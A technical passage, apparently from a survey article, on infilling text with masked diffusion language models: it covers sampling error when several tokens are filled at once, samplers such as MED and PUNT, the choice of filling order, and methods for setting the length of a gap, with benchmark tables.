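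The main practical obstacle to filling several gaps with a fill-in-the-middle model is its training format, which has room for only one. A program that needs three gaps filled has to fill them one at a time, and the "end" it supplies for the first gap still has two holes in it. The model's training didn't include such patterns, whereas a masked diffusion model's training routinely does. *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Language Models through Template Infilling* (Lee, Kim and Kwak, 2025) argues instead that fill-in-the-middle models have trouble with fixed pieces scattered through a text because they write from left to right and can't go back to make earlier tokens fit later constraints. That reason is not entirely convincing, because a model with all the fixed pieces in its input can read them before it writes anything, and filling the gaps in order is a valid way to sample them. A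 standard masked sampler can't go back and change its tokens either.

### Writing many drafts and reweighting them

A program can also apply the Bayes formula approximately, without special training. It has the model write many drafts for the gap from left to right, scores each draft by the probability of the fixed text that follows, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its score.

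With 100 drafts of the first token in the two-token example, about 90 are *a*, each with a score of 0.1, and about 10 are *b*, each with a score of 0.9. The scores in each group add up to about 9, so the program picks *a* about half the time, as it should. With only ten drafts, there is a 35% chance that none is *b*, and then the program can only pick *a*.

Longer texts need many more drafts, because the model writes each one without seeing the ending, and few happen to lead up to it. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, reduce the waste by scoring drafts along the way. The program extends the drafts in parallel, periodically dropping those with low scores and copying those with high scores. If there are several fixed pieces, it can do this each time the drafts reach one. Lew and colleagues list infilling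 among the method's uses and say it takes about as much computation as beam search, a common technique that extends a handful of candidate texts in parallel.

Sequential Monte Carlo approaches the exact distribution as the number of drafts grows, but it can't make up for a lack of good drafts. If a fixed sentence lies 200 tokens ahead, the program can't use that sentence's probability to choose which drafts to keep until they reach it, unless it has some way to estimate earlier which drafts will fit. Another family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts with a complete draft and makes many small random edits, keeping or rejecting each one according to how it changes the probability of the whole text. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* explains that this suits autoregressive models poorly, because after each edit the model has to rescore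 at least all the text that follows it.

### Comparing these methods with inpainting

Wu and colleagues compared the two families of models on Python functions with a piece missing, and ran each completed function against tests. The autoregressive models had all had fill-in-the-middle training. DreamCoder-7B is a masked diffusion model for code. These are some of the results, as the percentage of functions that passed:

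| Model | One line missing | Several lines missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (autoregressive) | 92.6 | 58.7 |
| Seed-Coder-8B (autoregressive) | 89.7 | 59.3 |
| DreamCoder-7B, always 64 masks | 55.5 | 43.2 |
| DreamCoder-7B, correct number of masks | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| DreamCoder-7B with DreamOn | 92.1 | 63.8 |

The diffusion model does badly when the gap is the wrong length for the missing text. An autoregressive model avoids this problem because its output can end at any length. DreamOn, a short extra round of training, teaches the diffusion model to add and remove masks as it generates. With DreamOn, DreamCoder matches the autoregressive model on single-line gaps and scores 4.5 points higher on longer ones.

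That lead isn't strong evidence that diffusion is better at infilling. The extra training used about 110,000 Python exercises with a gap in each solution, while Wu and colleagues tested the autoregressive models as released. The 69.0% isn't a fair comparison either, because knowing the correct length reveals something about the answer. The two families look about equal on code with one gap. Similarly, Li and colleagues found in 2022 that a small continuous diffusion model matched an autoregressive model they had trained from scratch for infilling.

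The methods differ more in what they allow and what they cost. As a rough illustration, take a text with 600 fixed tokens, a gap of 100, and another 300 fixed tokens. The last column counts how many token positions the network has to process in total, assuming that autoregressive models store and reuse their earlier work:

| Method | Later pieces the model can use while it fills a gap | Fixed text appears word for word | Positions processed |
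|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, with later text appended | None | Yes | 1,000 |
| Description in the prompt, whole text written out | Any number | Not guaranteed | 1,900 |
| Fill-in-the-middle | One | Yes | 1,000 |
| 100 drafts, reweighted | Any number, but only through the choice of drafts | Yes | 40,600 |
| Inpainting with LLaDA, one token per step | Any number | Yes | 100,000 |

The figure for inpainting is so high because the original LLaDA processes all 1,000 positions again at each of 100 steps. Keeping four tokens per step would cut it to 25,000 but lower accuracy. Horvitz and colleagues measured LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K at 77.0% with one token per step, 62.3% with two and 33.6% with four. Newer samplers that keep several tokens only when the model is confident lose much less accuracy. Lee and colleagues note that methods now exist for storing and reusing a diffusion model's computations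 without dividing the text into blocks. The number of positions processed is also a poor guide to waiting time, as DiffusionGemma's speed shows.

Reusing earlier computation matters most when the text keeps changing, as it does in a code editor. Bavarian and colleagues recommend giving the model the end of the document first, then the beginning, then the middle. When the programmer types another word before the gap, the model can reuse its computation for the end of the document and process only the new word. This order also scored slightly higher in their tests. LLaDA's attention runs in both directions, so an exact calculation has to start again after every new word.

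Inpainting's advantage with scattered text doesn't depend on being free to fill positions in any order. Horvitz and colleagues found that LLaDA and Dream did nearly as well when they filled positions strictly from left to right, except on Sudoku. In the two-token example, too, a masked diffusion model can fill the first position first and still produce *a* half the time, because the *1* is already in its input.

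## Whether the filled gaps match what the model has learned

In the two-token example, the supplied text left only one position to fill. Most gaps are longer, and for these the network outputs a separate probability distribution for each masked position, not one distribution over all the ways to fill the gap. This isn't a problem if the sampler keeps one token per denoising step, because the network then recomputes the distributions with each new token in place before the sampler picks the next. But a sampler that keeps two tokens from the same step can combine words that don't belong together.

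### Two blanks and two cities

Suppose the response contains "She flew to □ □ on Monday". In the training text, half of such sentences have "New York" and the other half have "Los Angeles". A perfectly trained network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. The sampler draws a token for each blank from these probabilities:

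| Result | Training text | Both blanks in one step | One blank per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Los York | 0% | 25% | 0% |

If the network fills both blanks at once, it makes an error half the time. Filling them one at a time prevents these errors, because the network gives "York" a probability of 1 once "New" is visible.

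More training can't fix this, since both distributions are already correct. In *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore separate this sampling error from model error, the inaccuracy of the network's own predictions.

Always taking the most probable token at each position doesn't help either. If the training text has "New York" 40% of the time, "San Francisco" 30% and "San Diego" 30%, the most probable first token is "San" and the most probable second token is "York", which gives "San York". *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) gives a subtler example, in which the most probable token at each position forms a pair that occurs in the data but isn't the most common.

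### Measuring the error

The usual measure of this error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p as the correct distribution over ways to fill the gap, and q as the distribution that results from filling it all at once, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Each real city has p = 0.5 and q = 0.25, so the logarithm is 1 for both and the divergence is 1 bit.

The divergence can also be written in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An even choice between two options has an entropy H of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For k positions filled together,

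$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(x_i)-H(x_1,\dots,x_k)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(x_i)$$

In the example, each blank has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the pair, because there are only two cities to choose from. The error is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and the bound on the right is 2 bits. Horvitz and colleagues prove the bound and use it in a sampler. The bound is useful because a program can compute it from a single pass through the network, whereas the exact error depends on the entropy of the whole gap, which the network doesn't output.

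A program can get a slightly better bound, without extra computation, by leaving the gap's most uncertain position out of the sum. This works because the entropy of the whole gap is at least as large as the entropy of that position. For the two cities, the new bound is exactly 1 bit. According to Horvitz and colleagues, an earlier method called the EB sampler uses this bound to decide how many positions to fill.

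Zhang and colleagues warn that the KL divergence in this direction can make the problem look small. It averages over correct texts, so "New Angeles" and "Los York" contribute nothing to it. The reverse divergence, D(q‖p), averages over the sampler's output and is infinite here, because the sampler produces pairs with zero probability in the training text.

A program could remove the error by checking each result and starting again when it is wrong. For one pair of blanks, that takes two attempts on average. But Zhang and colleagues show that the expected computation for exact checking grows exponentially with the divergence. If a sampler fills ten such pairs in one step and accepts or rejects them all together, it needs 1,024 attempts on average. Remasking doubtful tokens takes much less computation, but it doesn't guarantee the correct distribution.

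### How supplied text changes the error

A hint that settles the city removes the error. If the fixed text after the blanks is "and saw a show on Broadway", a good network gives "New" and "York" probabilities close to 1. Both entropies are then close to zero, and so is the bound. A weaker hint removes part of the error:

| Probability of New York, given the hint | Mismatched pairs when filled together | Error (bits) | Bound (bits) |
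|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Supplied text can also create an error where there was none. In the sentence "The red die showed □ and the blue die showed □", the two numbers are unrelated, so a sampler can safely fill both blanks at once. If a user fixes the words "for a total of 7" after this, each blank can still hold any number from 1 to 6 with equal probability, so the network's separate predictions don't change. But only one blue number now fits each red number, so filling both blanks at once gives the wrong total five times out of six. The error rises from 0 to 2.6 bits.

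A fixed answer at the end of a calculation can make the numbers before it depend on one another in the same way. Anyone who supplies an ending therefore has a particular reason to fill the gap slowly or use a sampler that checks for these dependencies.

### Keeping several tokens per step

LLaDA's drop in accuracy on GSM8K, mentioned earlier, comes from a wider set of tests in which Horvitz and colleagues always kept a fixed number of tokens per step. The responses had 128 positions in blocks of eight (32 positions for Sudoku), and the sampler kept the predictions with the lowest entropy. Scores are in percent:

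| Tokens per step | GSM8K, LLaDA | GSM8K, Dream | HumanEval, Dream | Sudoku, LLaDA | Sudoku, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.95 | 75.73 | 51.82 | 47.64 | 61.26 |
| 2 | 62.31 | 57.69 | 20.12 | 50.79 | 57.59 |
| 4 | 33.58 | 28.50 | 12.19 | 29.32 | 42.93 |

With two tokens per step, Dream loses even more on code than on arithmetic. Larger blocks make the loss worse, and with blocks of 32 LLaDA falls to 36.24% on GSM8K. Performance drops less on Sudoku, and LLaDA gains slightly at two tokens per step. One likely reason is that the digits already on the board often determine several empty cells at once, so a model can fill them together without error.

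Keeping a fixed number of tokens at each step is a poor rule because some steps have many safe positions and others have one. Horvitz and colleagues' own sampler, multi-token entropy decoding (MED), varies the number. At each step it keeps every prediction whose entropy is below a threshold, up to a maximum number. If no prediction qualifies, it keeps the one with the lowest entropy. With a threshold of 0.2, a position with only two plausible tokens qualifies if one of them has a probability of at least about 95%.

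They tested MED on GSM8K with blocks of 32:

| Sampler | LLaDA, accuracy | LLaDA, passes through the network | Dream, accuracy | Dream, passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per step | 78.01% | 128 | 75.81% | 128 |
| Two tokens per step | 36.24% | 64 | 19.79% | 64 |
| MED, threshold 0.2 | 78.01% | 85 | 75.82% | 80 |

On HumanEval, MED needed about half as many passes as one-at-a-time filling, with no loss of accuracy. The bound limits the error in each step to the threshold times the maximum number of tokens, here 0.2 × 32 = 6.4. Horvitz and colleagues measured a divergence from one-at-a-time filling of only 1.5 for a whole LLaDA response, compared with 92.6 for two tokens per step. The bound is therefore very loose, and the evidence that MED works comes from the measurements.

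MED measures how uncertain each position is, not whether the positions depend on each other. If two blanks held the results of unrelated dice rolls, it would unnecessarily fill them one at a time. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces PUNT, a sampler that tests for dependence directly. PUNT sorts the masked positions by confidence, tentatively fills half of them, and runs the network again. If a prediction in the other half changes noticeably, PUNT leaves that position masked for a later step. It repeats the test with different halves, and six tests are enough for 64 masked positions.

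In the city example, tentatively filling in "New" changes the prediction for the second blank from an even split to "York" with certainty, so PUNT waits before filling that blank. With two unrelated dice, filling in one number doesn't change the prediction for the other, so PUNT fills both. If the dice must total 7, the red number determines the blue one, so PUNT waits again.

On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, PUNT's accuracy was up to 16% higher than the other samplers', including one that filled a single position at a time. Filling one position at a time doesn't produce mismatched tokens, so PUNT's advantage over that sampler probably comes from the order in which it fills positions. Azangulov and colleagues observed that PUNT tended to set up the structure of paragraphs before filling in the details.

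### Which position to fill next

The order of filling matters because real predictions contain errors, and each later prediction builds on the tokens already in place. Zhang and colleagues use this to justify filling easy positions first. In their bound on the total error, earlier uncertainty adds more to the total. If each step increases earlier errors by 10%, uncertainty at the first of ten positions adds 2.4 times as much as the same uncertainty at the last. The argument depends on the network making its largest errors where it is most uncertain.

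That assumption often fails when LLaDA and Dream are free to fill any position in the response. Horvitz and colleagues compared several orders, with one token per step and scores in percent:

| Order | GSM8K, LLaDA | GSM8K, Dream | HumanEval, Dream | Sudoku, LLaDA | Sudoku, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly left to right | 75.96 | 74.98 | 53.65 | 36.13 | 17.28 |
| Lowest entropy first, anywhere | 53.44 | 34.11 | 32.92 | 47.64 | 61.26 |
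| Lowest entropy first, in blocks of 8 | 76.95 | 75.73 | 51.82 | 38.74 | 44.50 |

Sudoku is the only task where strict left-to-right filling does badly, probably because the easiest cells are scattered across the grid. On GSM8K, both models filled the leftmost masked position about half the time, even with blocks of 32.

The free order does poorly on GSM8K because the network has unwarranted confidence in end-of-sequence tokens and in answers that no reasoning yet supports. The overuse of end-of-sequence tokens described earlier cut Dream's solutions to an average of 24 tokens, compared with 103 when it used blocks of 32. LLaDA's answer appeared at step 17 on average, before any supporting reasoning, compared with step 83 when it used blocks of 32.

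A different rule for choosing positions can make the free order work. *DOS* (Zhou, Hu and Huang, 2026) uses the network's attention instead of its confidence, and fills the masked position with the largest share of its attention on visible tokens. On GSM8K, with 512 positions in a single block, LLaDA scored between 31.69% and 33.76% under three confidence-type rules and 84.31% under the attention rule. Dream rose from about 31% to 80.21%. Neither network's weights were changed.

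This rule might suit inpainting well, because the supplied text is visible from the start and the sampler would begin with the positions that depend on it most. But Zhou and colleagues tested only ordinary generation, and their main comparison doesn't include left-to-right filling.

### One network, several distributions

Each filling rule also gives the same network a different distribution over texts, and Turok and colleagues showed how to compute the exact probability of a text under any fixed rule. A program replays the sampler on the finished text. At each step it uses the rule to choose a position, records the probability the network gives to the true token there, and reveals that token. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the text. The method works because a fixed rule can produce a given text through only one sequence of steps.

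They used it to have LLaDA answer multiple-choice questions by picking the most probable option. Across six tests, LLaDA averaged 56.8% when the replay followed the confidence rule and 58.5% when it went from left to right. On a reading-comprehension test for law school applicants, the scores were 60.2% and 65.1%. The network and the answer options were the same, and both replays revealed one token at a time. If LLaDA's predictions were perfectly consistent with one another, each option would have the same probability in both orders, and the scores would be identical.

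Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, explains what it means for predictions not to fit together. Take the two-token example again. Suppose the network's left-to-right predictions are all correct, so the first token is *a* with probability 0.9 and *1* follows it with probability 0.1. The network also correctly gives *1* a probability of 0.18 in second place when both positions are masked. But when it sees a mask followed by *1*, it gives *a* a probability of 0.6, where the correct value is 0.5. The text "*a 1*" then has two probabilities:

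- Filling left to right gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- Filling right to left gives 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108.

No single distribution over two-token texts agrees with both. Kim measures the mismatch by the log of the ratio of the two numbers, which is zero when the predictions are consistent. For longer gaps, a program can turn any filling order into any other by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and the total mismatch is the sum of the mismatches from these swaps.

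The training loss scores each prediction separately, and nothing in the network's design forces the predictions to agree, so Kim treats perfect consistency as a special case. He also proves that ideal training would produce it, which means that writing language in one direction doesn't by itself make the predictions inconsistent. The cause must be imperfect learning, for example because training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible mask patterns. Kim's paper is purely theoretical, so the size of the mismatch for typical gaps in LLaDA or Dream remains open. Turok and colleagues' results show only that it is large enough to change some answers.

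### What "exact" sampling would require

Horvitz and colleagues write that masked diffusion models can sample exactly from the distribution of reasoning that leads to a given answer, because a program can fix the answer in place and fill in the rest. This claim depends on their stated assumption that the network's predictions define one consistent joint distribution.

Without that assumption, it isn't clear what the exact distribution would be. If the inconsistent two-token network generates many texts from left to right, half of those that end in *1* will begin with *a*, but when the same network inpaints with *1* fixed in second place, it produces *a* 60% of the time. Here the left-to-right result happens to match the training text, but in another network inpainting could be more accurate. It is safer to say that inpainting samples from the network's own predictions for the gap, which approximate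 the correct conditional distribution as well as the training allows.

Exact sampling also requires the sampler to keep only one token per step, or only tokens that don't depend on each other. Horvitz and colleagues generated some of their reasoning for known answers with MED, so those samples were approximate even under their own assumption. The sampler also has to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Many benchmark runs always take the most probable token, which produces a single output rather than a random sample.

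A less obvious problem arises when some samplers measure confidence by the probability of the token just drawn, which Azangulov and colleagues list as a common score. Suppose there are two unrelated blanks. The first is "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and the second is one of two tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The sampler draws a token for each blank and keeps the one with the higher probability. If it draws "no", it always keeps the other blank's token and draws the first blank again. "No" therefore ends up in the text only if it is drawn twice in a row, which happens 1% of the time instead of 10%, even though the predictions are perfect and the sampler keeps one token per step.

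*Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment that replaced the trained network with a source of correct predictions. As the number of denoising steps grew, the output of three samplers, including ReMDM, came closer to that of an autoregressive reference. The output of LLaDA's sampler still differed from the reference and became more repetitive. A preference for likely tokens would have this effect. It may be harmless or even useful for someone who wants a single good way to fill a gap, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how often the model would write each alternative.

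### Getting models to write out of order

Current masked diffusion models can fill positions in any order, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, found that they mostly don't write as people often do, sketching the structure first and adding details later. The researchers had Dream and several related 7-billion-parameter models write Python programs, choosing positions by confidence. They then compared the structure of each program with that of 32 programs the same model had written strictly from left to right.

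Programs written using the confidence rules closely resembled their nearest left-to-right counterparts. Programs written in random order, even those that passed the tests, resembled left-to-right programs much less. Other correct solutions therefore existed, but the confidence rules tended not to produce them. The same was true of a rule that another team had trained with reinforcement learning.

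Kim and colleagues trace this to what they call positional uncertainty. Early on, the network's predictions may already show that a function needs a "return" statement, but not on which line. Suppose "return" has a probability of 0.2 at each of four positions, for a total of 0.8. The sampler still chooses a closing bracket with a probability of 0.6 at the next free position, because it compares probabilities at individual positions, not totals. Tokens with an obvious place usually continue existing text, so the sampler tends to revert to writing from left to right. In the models' actual predictions, many of the tokens with the highest totals were spread across several positions, and the sampler passed over them.

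Two remedies have been tried, both of which require training. One is FlexMDM, which can insert new masks between existing tokens, so a token's final position can still change. Kim and colleagues converted the code model Dream-Coder to this design with about 2.6 million training examples. The new model moved back and forth between unfinished parts of a program much more than the original did. With four attempts at each HumanEval problem, FlexMDM solved 78.69% and Dream-Coder 81.34%, but with 16 attempts FlexMDM solved more. This fits the idea that writing out of order makes solutions more varied without making each one better.

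LatentMDM chooses which whole segment to write next, such as a line of code, and a small autoregressive decoder then writes it. On GSM8K, choosing the segment with the highest confidence scored over 6% higher than writing the segments from left to right or in random order. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that letting a model choose the order can improve results on a task other than puzzles, but the model had only 125 million parameters and was trained on arithmetic problems with solutions in Python.

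Supplied text is another way to handle positional uncertainty, and it requires no retraining. If a programmer fixes "return False" as the last line of a function, its position is set and the model can condition on it when writing the loop above. Kim and colleagues didn't test this. The programmer would also have to decide where to put the line, which is hard for the model, by judging how much room the loop needs.

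## Where fixed text goes and how much room is left around it

Supplied text fixes the length of the gap before it, and the model has to fill every position in that gap. At the end of an ordinary response, the model can fill spare positions with end-of-sequence tokens. That doesn't work inside a gap, because those tokens appeared only after the end of the text in the training data.

### Too little room and too much

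Take the pencil problem again, in which Mia has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9. Suppose a template fixes the words "Reasoning:" and "Answer:". The full working, "3 × 12 = 36 . 36 − 9 = 27 .", takes 12 tokens. Invented results for three gap lengths might look like this:

| Positions between the anchors | Response |
|---|---|
| 6 | **Reasoning:** 3 × 12 = 36 . **Answer:** 36 |
| 12 | **Reasoning:** 3 × 12 = 36 . 36 − 9 = 27 . **Answer:** 27 |
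| 20 | **Reasoning:** 3 × 12 = 36 . 36 − 9 = 27 . 36 − 9 = 27 . 27 . **Answer:** 27 |

The short gap cuts the working off after the first calculation, and the model then gives that result as the answer. The long gap has eight more positions than the working needs, so the model fills them by repeating itself. The repetition is harmless here, but extra code can change what a program does. Wu and colleagues give an example in which DreamCoder-7B, given too many masks, added an incorrect condition, "depth > 0".

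They also measured how often DreamCoder's completed functions passed their tests with different numbers of masks in the gap (in percent):

| Missing text | 4 masks | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 24.9 | 61.2 | 72.6 | 62.4 | 55.5 | 93.3 |
| Several lines | 5.5 | 14.7 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 43.2 | 69.0 |

The best fixed length was 16 for single lines and 64 for longer passages, and both scored more than 20 points lower than the correct length.

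An experiment in *Predict, Don't Iterate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely a model fits its text to the space available. Given "I have 13 books, and you have 23 books. We have □ □ books.", LLaDA correctly filled the two blanks with the two tokens of "36". The researchers then removed one mask but left its position number unused, so the numbering still had room for two tokens. LLaDA wrote only the digit that belonged at the remaining mask's position, which was "3" when the unused number came after the mask and "6" when it came before.

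### Template Infilling

Lee and colleagues spread several anchors across the response and let the gaps between them grow. They use one template for each kind of task, so every mathematics problem gets the same anchors, such as "Let me work through this problem", "Proceeding to the next logical step:" and "Therefore, the answer is:". For Python functions, the anchors are comments such as "Process the logic".

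Some problems need more working than others, so the sampler checks each gap at every denoising step. If the model's confidence in its least certain token falls below a threshold τ, the sampler adds δ masks to that gap:

$$|M_i| \leftarrow |M_i| + \delta \quad\text{if}\quad \min_{x_j \in M_i} p_\theta(x_j) < \tau$$

Here $|M_i|$ is the length of gap i. In the experiments, the sampler could add up to 8 masks at a time, up to 10 times, for a total of up to 80 extra positions. Later anchors move right but stay in the same order.

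The rule treats low confidence as a sign of too little space, but confidence can be low for other reasons. For example, the rule might be triggered just because "so" and "therefore" would both fit. The rule also never shortens a gap, so it can prevent cut-off reasoning but not repetition.

Lee and colleagues tested the base and fine-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream. The fourth test, Trip Planning, scores how many of a traveller's constraints a plan satisfies. Each cell shows the score without and then with the template:

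| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | Trip Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 51.63 → 49.89 | 3.2 → 11.6 | 35.4 → 28.05 | 15.44 → 15.50 | 26.42 → 26.26 |
| LLaDA, fine-tuned | 49.58 → 71.49 | 17.0 → 21.8 | 15.85 → 32.93 | 12.13 → 12.06 | 23.64 → 34.57 |
| Dream, base | 8.87 → 44.58 | 3.6 → 14.4 | 18.29 → 29.88 | 1.13 → 15.94 | 7.97 → 26.20 |
| Dream, fine-tuned | 35.86 → 39.80 | 11.4 → 12.8 | 20.12 → 33.54 | 0.63 → 16.31 | 17.00 → 25.61 |

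The main result in *Unlocking Diffusion Language Models through Template Infilling* (Lee, Kim and Kwak, 2026) is an average gain of 9.40 percentage points, but the gains varied by model. The base version of Dream gained 18 points, while the base version of LLaDA gained nothing on average and lost more than 7 points on HumanEval. The table therefore doesn't support the claim on the project page for their talk at ACL (a computational linguistics conference) that the method "consistently improves the reported settings".

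Putting similar guidance at the start of the response, instead of spreading it out, mostly didn't help. The LLaDA base model's GSM8K score fell from 51.63% to 22.74%, and Dream's base model scored 8.79%. So the text's position mattered, although the wording wasn't identical in the two conditions.

The scores without templates are low because Lee and colleagues gave each response 128 positions and let the sampler fill them in any order, without blocks. This often makes LLaDA and Dream end the response too early or write the answer before the reasoning (see the previous section). With blocks of eight, both models scored about 76% on GSM8K in Horvitz and colleagues' tests. Prompts and other settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but neither fine-tuned model reached that level even with a template.

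Templates may work partly by preventing the same errors that blocks prevent. An anchor such as "Therefore, the answer is:" near the end makes it harder for the model to stop too early and marks a place for the answer after the reasoning. Lee and colleagues make a related argument, based on their finding that Dream's base model filled positions in a chaotic order without a template and in a more logical order with one. They didn't test templates together with blocks, so it's unclear how much a template would add to a sampler that already works well.

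They did break down the gain for Dream's base model on GSM8K:

| Method | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 8.87% | |
| Short anchors, fixed gaps | 24.94% | +16.07 |
| Anchors with more detailed instructions, fixed gaps | 36.00% | +11.06 |
| The same anchors, with gaps that can widen | 44.58% | +8.58 |

The widening added the fewest points of the three changes, though Lee and colleagues call it "the most significant performance leap". It also gave the model more positions in total, and they didn't test a fixed template with equally long gaps, so the last 8.58 points could come from the extra room rather than the rule for adding it.

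Moving the anchors had less effect. Accuracy fell from 44.58% to 40.33% with the middle anchor closer to the start, to 43.59% with it closer to the end, and to 43.67% with the answer anchor moved forward. On a test with 1,319 problems, the drops of about one point could be chance, but the four-point drop probably isn't. These runs used widening, which may have made up for some of the badly placed anchors.

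### Predicting where a gap should end

Template Infilling starts filling a gap before it knows the right length. The method of Han and colleagues, Dynamic Infilling Anchors, first estimates the length and then writes the text. Their template has tags that open and close a reasoning part and an answer part. The method works like this:

1. Start with a short row of masks, divide it into two equal blocks, and put the opening tag at the start of each.
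2. Run the network once on the prompt and the reasoning block, and look for the closing tag, or part of it, among the predictions.
3. If the tag doesn't appear with enough confidence, add a few masks to the block and repeat step 2, up to a maximum length.
4. If it does appear, cut the block off there and fix the complete closing tag in place. If it appears in several places, use the first.
5. Turn the other predictions back into masks and fill them over many denoising steps.
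6. Do the same for the answer block, with the finished reasoning now visible.

Suppose the block in the pencil problem starts with 8 masks, and the working takes 12 tokens. The network might not predict a closing tag in the first pass. Adding four masks makes room for the working but not the tag. With another four, the network may predict the tag just after the working, and the sampler cuts off whatever follows the tag.

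The confidence threshold is very low, at 0.065 for GSM8K and 0.05 for MATH, because a single pass over a row of masks produces only vague predictions.

Han and colleagues compared this method with fixed anchors and with instructions in the prompt, using Dream. "Format" is the percentage of responses that followed the required structure exactly, and "correct" is the percentage that contained the right answer:

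| Method | GSM8K, format | GSM8K, correct | MATH, format | MATH, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, instructions only | 0.00 | 68.99 | 0.00 | 25.14 |
| Fine-tuned model, instructions only | 0.00 | 15.01 | 0.00 | 25.28 |
| Fixed anchors | 58.83 | 14.86 | 29.10 | 21.52 |
| Dynamic Infilling Anchors | 72.63 | 46.78 | 76.82 | 20.08 |

The method roughly tripled accuracy on GSM8K compared with fixed anchors. But Dream's base model scored 22 points higher when it did not follow the format, so the template still reduced accuracy substantially. On MATH, the method greatly improved the format but slightly reduced accuracy.

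Both kinds of length failure appear in the sample responses. In one problem, the model had to work out how many times Peter can go to the cinema with $42 if a ticket and popcorn cost $7 each. With fixed anchors, it filled the reasoning and the answer with full stops, then repeated the set of tags until it ran out of room. Dynamic Infilling Anchors also set some lengths incorrectly, and in one response the model padded the end of its reasoning with repeated tokens.

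The number of masks that the sampler adds at a time has a surprisingly large effect. These results use the thresholds given above:

| Masks added at a time | GSM8K, format | GSM8K, correct | MATH, format | MATH, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.54 | 14.71 | 90.42 | 7.58 |
| 4 | 58.91 | 47.54 | 77.96 | 18.88 |
| 8 | 56.56 | 48.37 | 75.00 | 20.54 |

Han and colleagues explain that small additions make the sampler cut the reasoning off too early, probably because it checks for a closing tag more often while the block is still short. With such a low threshold, each check is another chance to stop by mistake. The response then has correct tags but too little reasoning between them.

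The middle row also casts doubt on part of the main result. It lists the same threshold and step size as the main comparison, but its GSM8K format score is 58.91%, not 72.63%. At 58.91%, the method would be no better than fixed anchors at keeping the format, though still far more accurate.

On GSM8K, searching for the right length made responses take about two and a half times as long as with fixed anchors. On MATH, responses took slightly less time with the search, because the sampler avoided filling positions they didn't need.

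For a gap with text on both sides, Xu and colleagues estimate the length without a search. They put a single mask in the gap, run the diffusion model once, and pass its internal values at the mask and the nearest visible tokens to a small separate network that predicts the length. The diffusion model needs no retraining. Because the estimate may be slightly off, they try several nearby lengths in parallel and keep the version that reads most naturally and leads best into the fixed text that follows.

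Across five models, this method's pass rate on coding tests was 4.8 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method, and it ran 1.82 times as fast. It took less than 10% longer than ordinary filling. Xu and colleagues designed it for one gap between a beginning and an end. With several gaps, the lengths can depend on one another, because a step the model writes out in one gap doesn't need space in the next.

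### Models that add and remove positions

Developers can also train a model to change the length of a gap while filling it. In DreamOn, Wu and colleagues add two special tokens to the vocabulary. When the model predicts "expand" at a masked position, the sampler replaces that position with two masks. When it predicts "delete", the sampler removes the position. If every later position in the gap is still masked, the sampler removes those in the same step. For gaps that started with 64 masks, this shortcut reduced the average number of steps from 122.8 to 52.4.

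To teach the model when to use these tokens, the training program replaces some runs of hidden text with a single "expand" token and adds up to 64 "delete" tokens at the end of the gap. The extra training took about five hours on eight processors.

Wu and colleagues then switched off each ability in turn. These are the pass rates for functions with one line missing, in percent:

| Version | 4 masks at the start | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
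|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamOn | 88.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Without "delete" | 87.8 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 62.3 | 37.8 |
| Without "expand" | 25.1 | 71.6 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 91.5 |

The model fails on gaps that start too long if it lacks "delete", and on gaps that start too short if it lacks "expand". With both, the starting length hardly matters for single lines, but for longer passages the pass rate rises from 50.2% with 4 starting masks to 63.8% with 64. Each "expand" adds only one position, so a short gap needs many expansions to reach the right length.

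*Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion* (2025) also describes a larger, 8-billion-parameter version of FlexMDM, the model from the previous section that inserts new masks between existing tokens. The paper reports substantial gains in mathematics and in filling gaps in code.

*Beyond Masks* (2026) trains a model to reinsert deleted tokens instead of filling in masks, so nobody has to choose a length for a gap. A model that can insert tokens anywhere could put new words in the middle of fixed text, so the sampler would have to block insertions there. The fixed text would then keep its wording and order, but its final position would depend on how much the model wrote before it.

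### Adding text partway through generation

All of these methods place their supplied text before the model starts to fill the gap around it. A program can also add text later, since the network reprocesses the whole sequence at each full pass. *DIP* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to add worked examples to the prompt while LLaDA is generating its response. This isn't inpainting, since the examples don't go into the response, but it shows that the surrounding text can change during generation.

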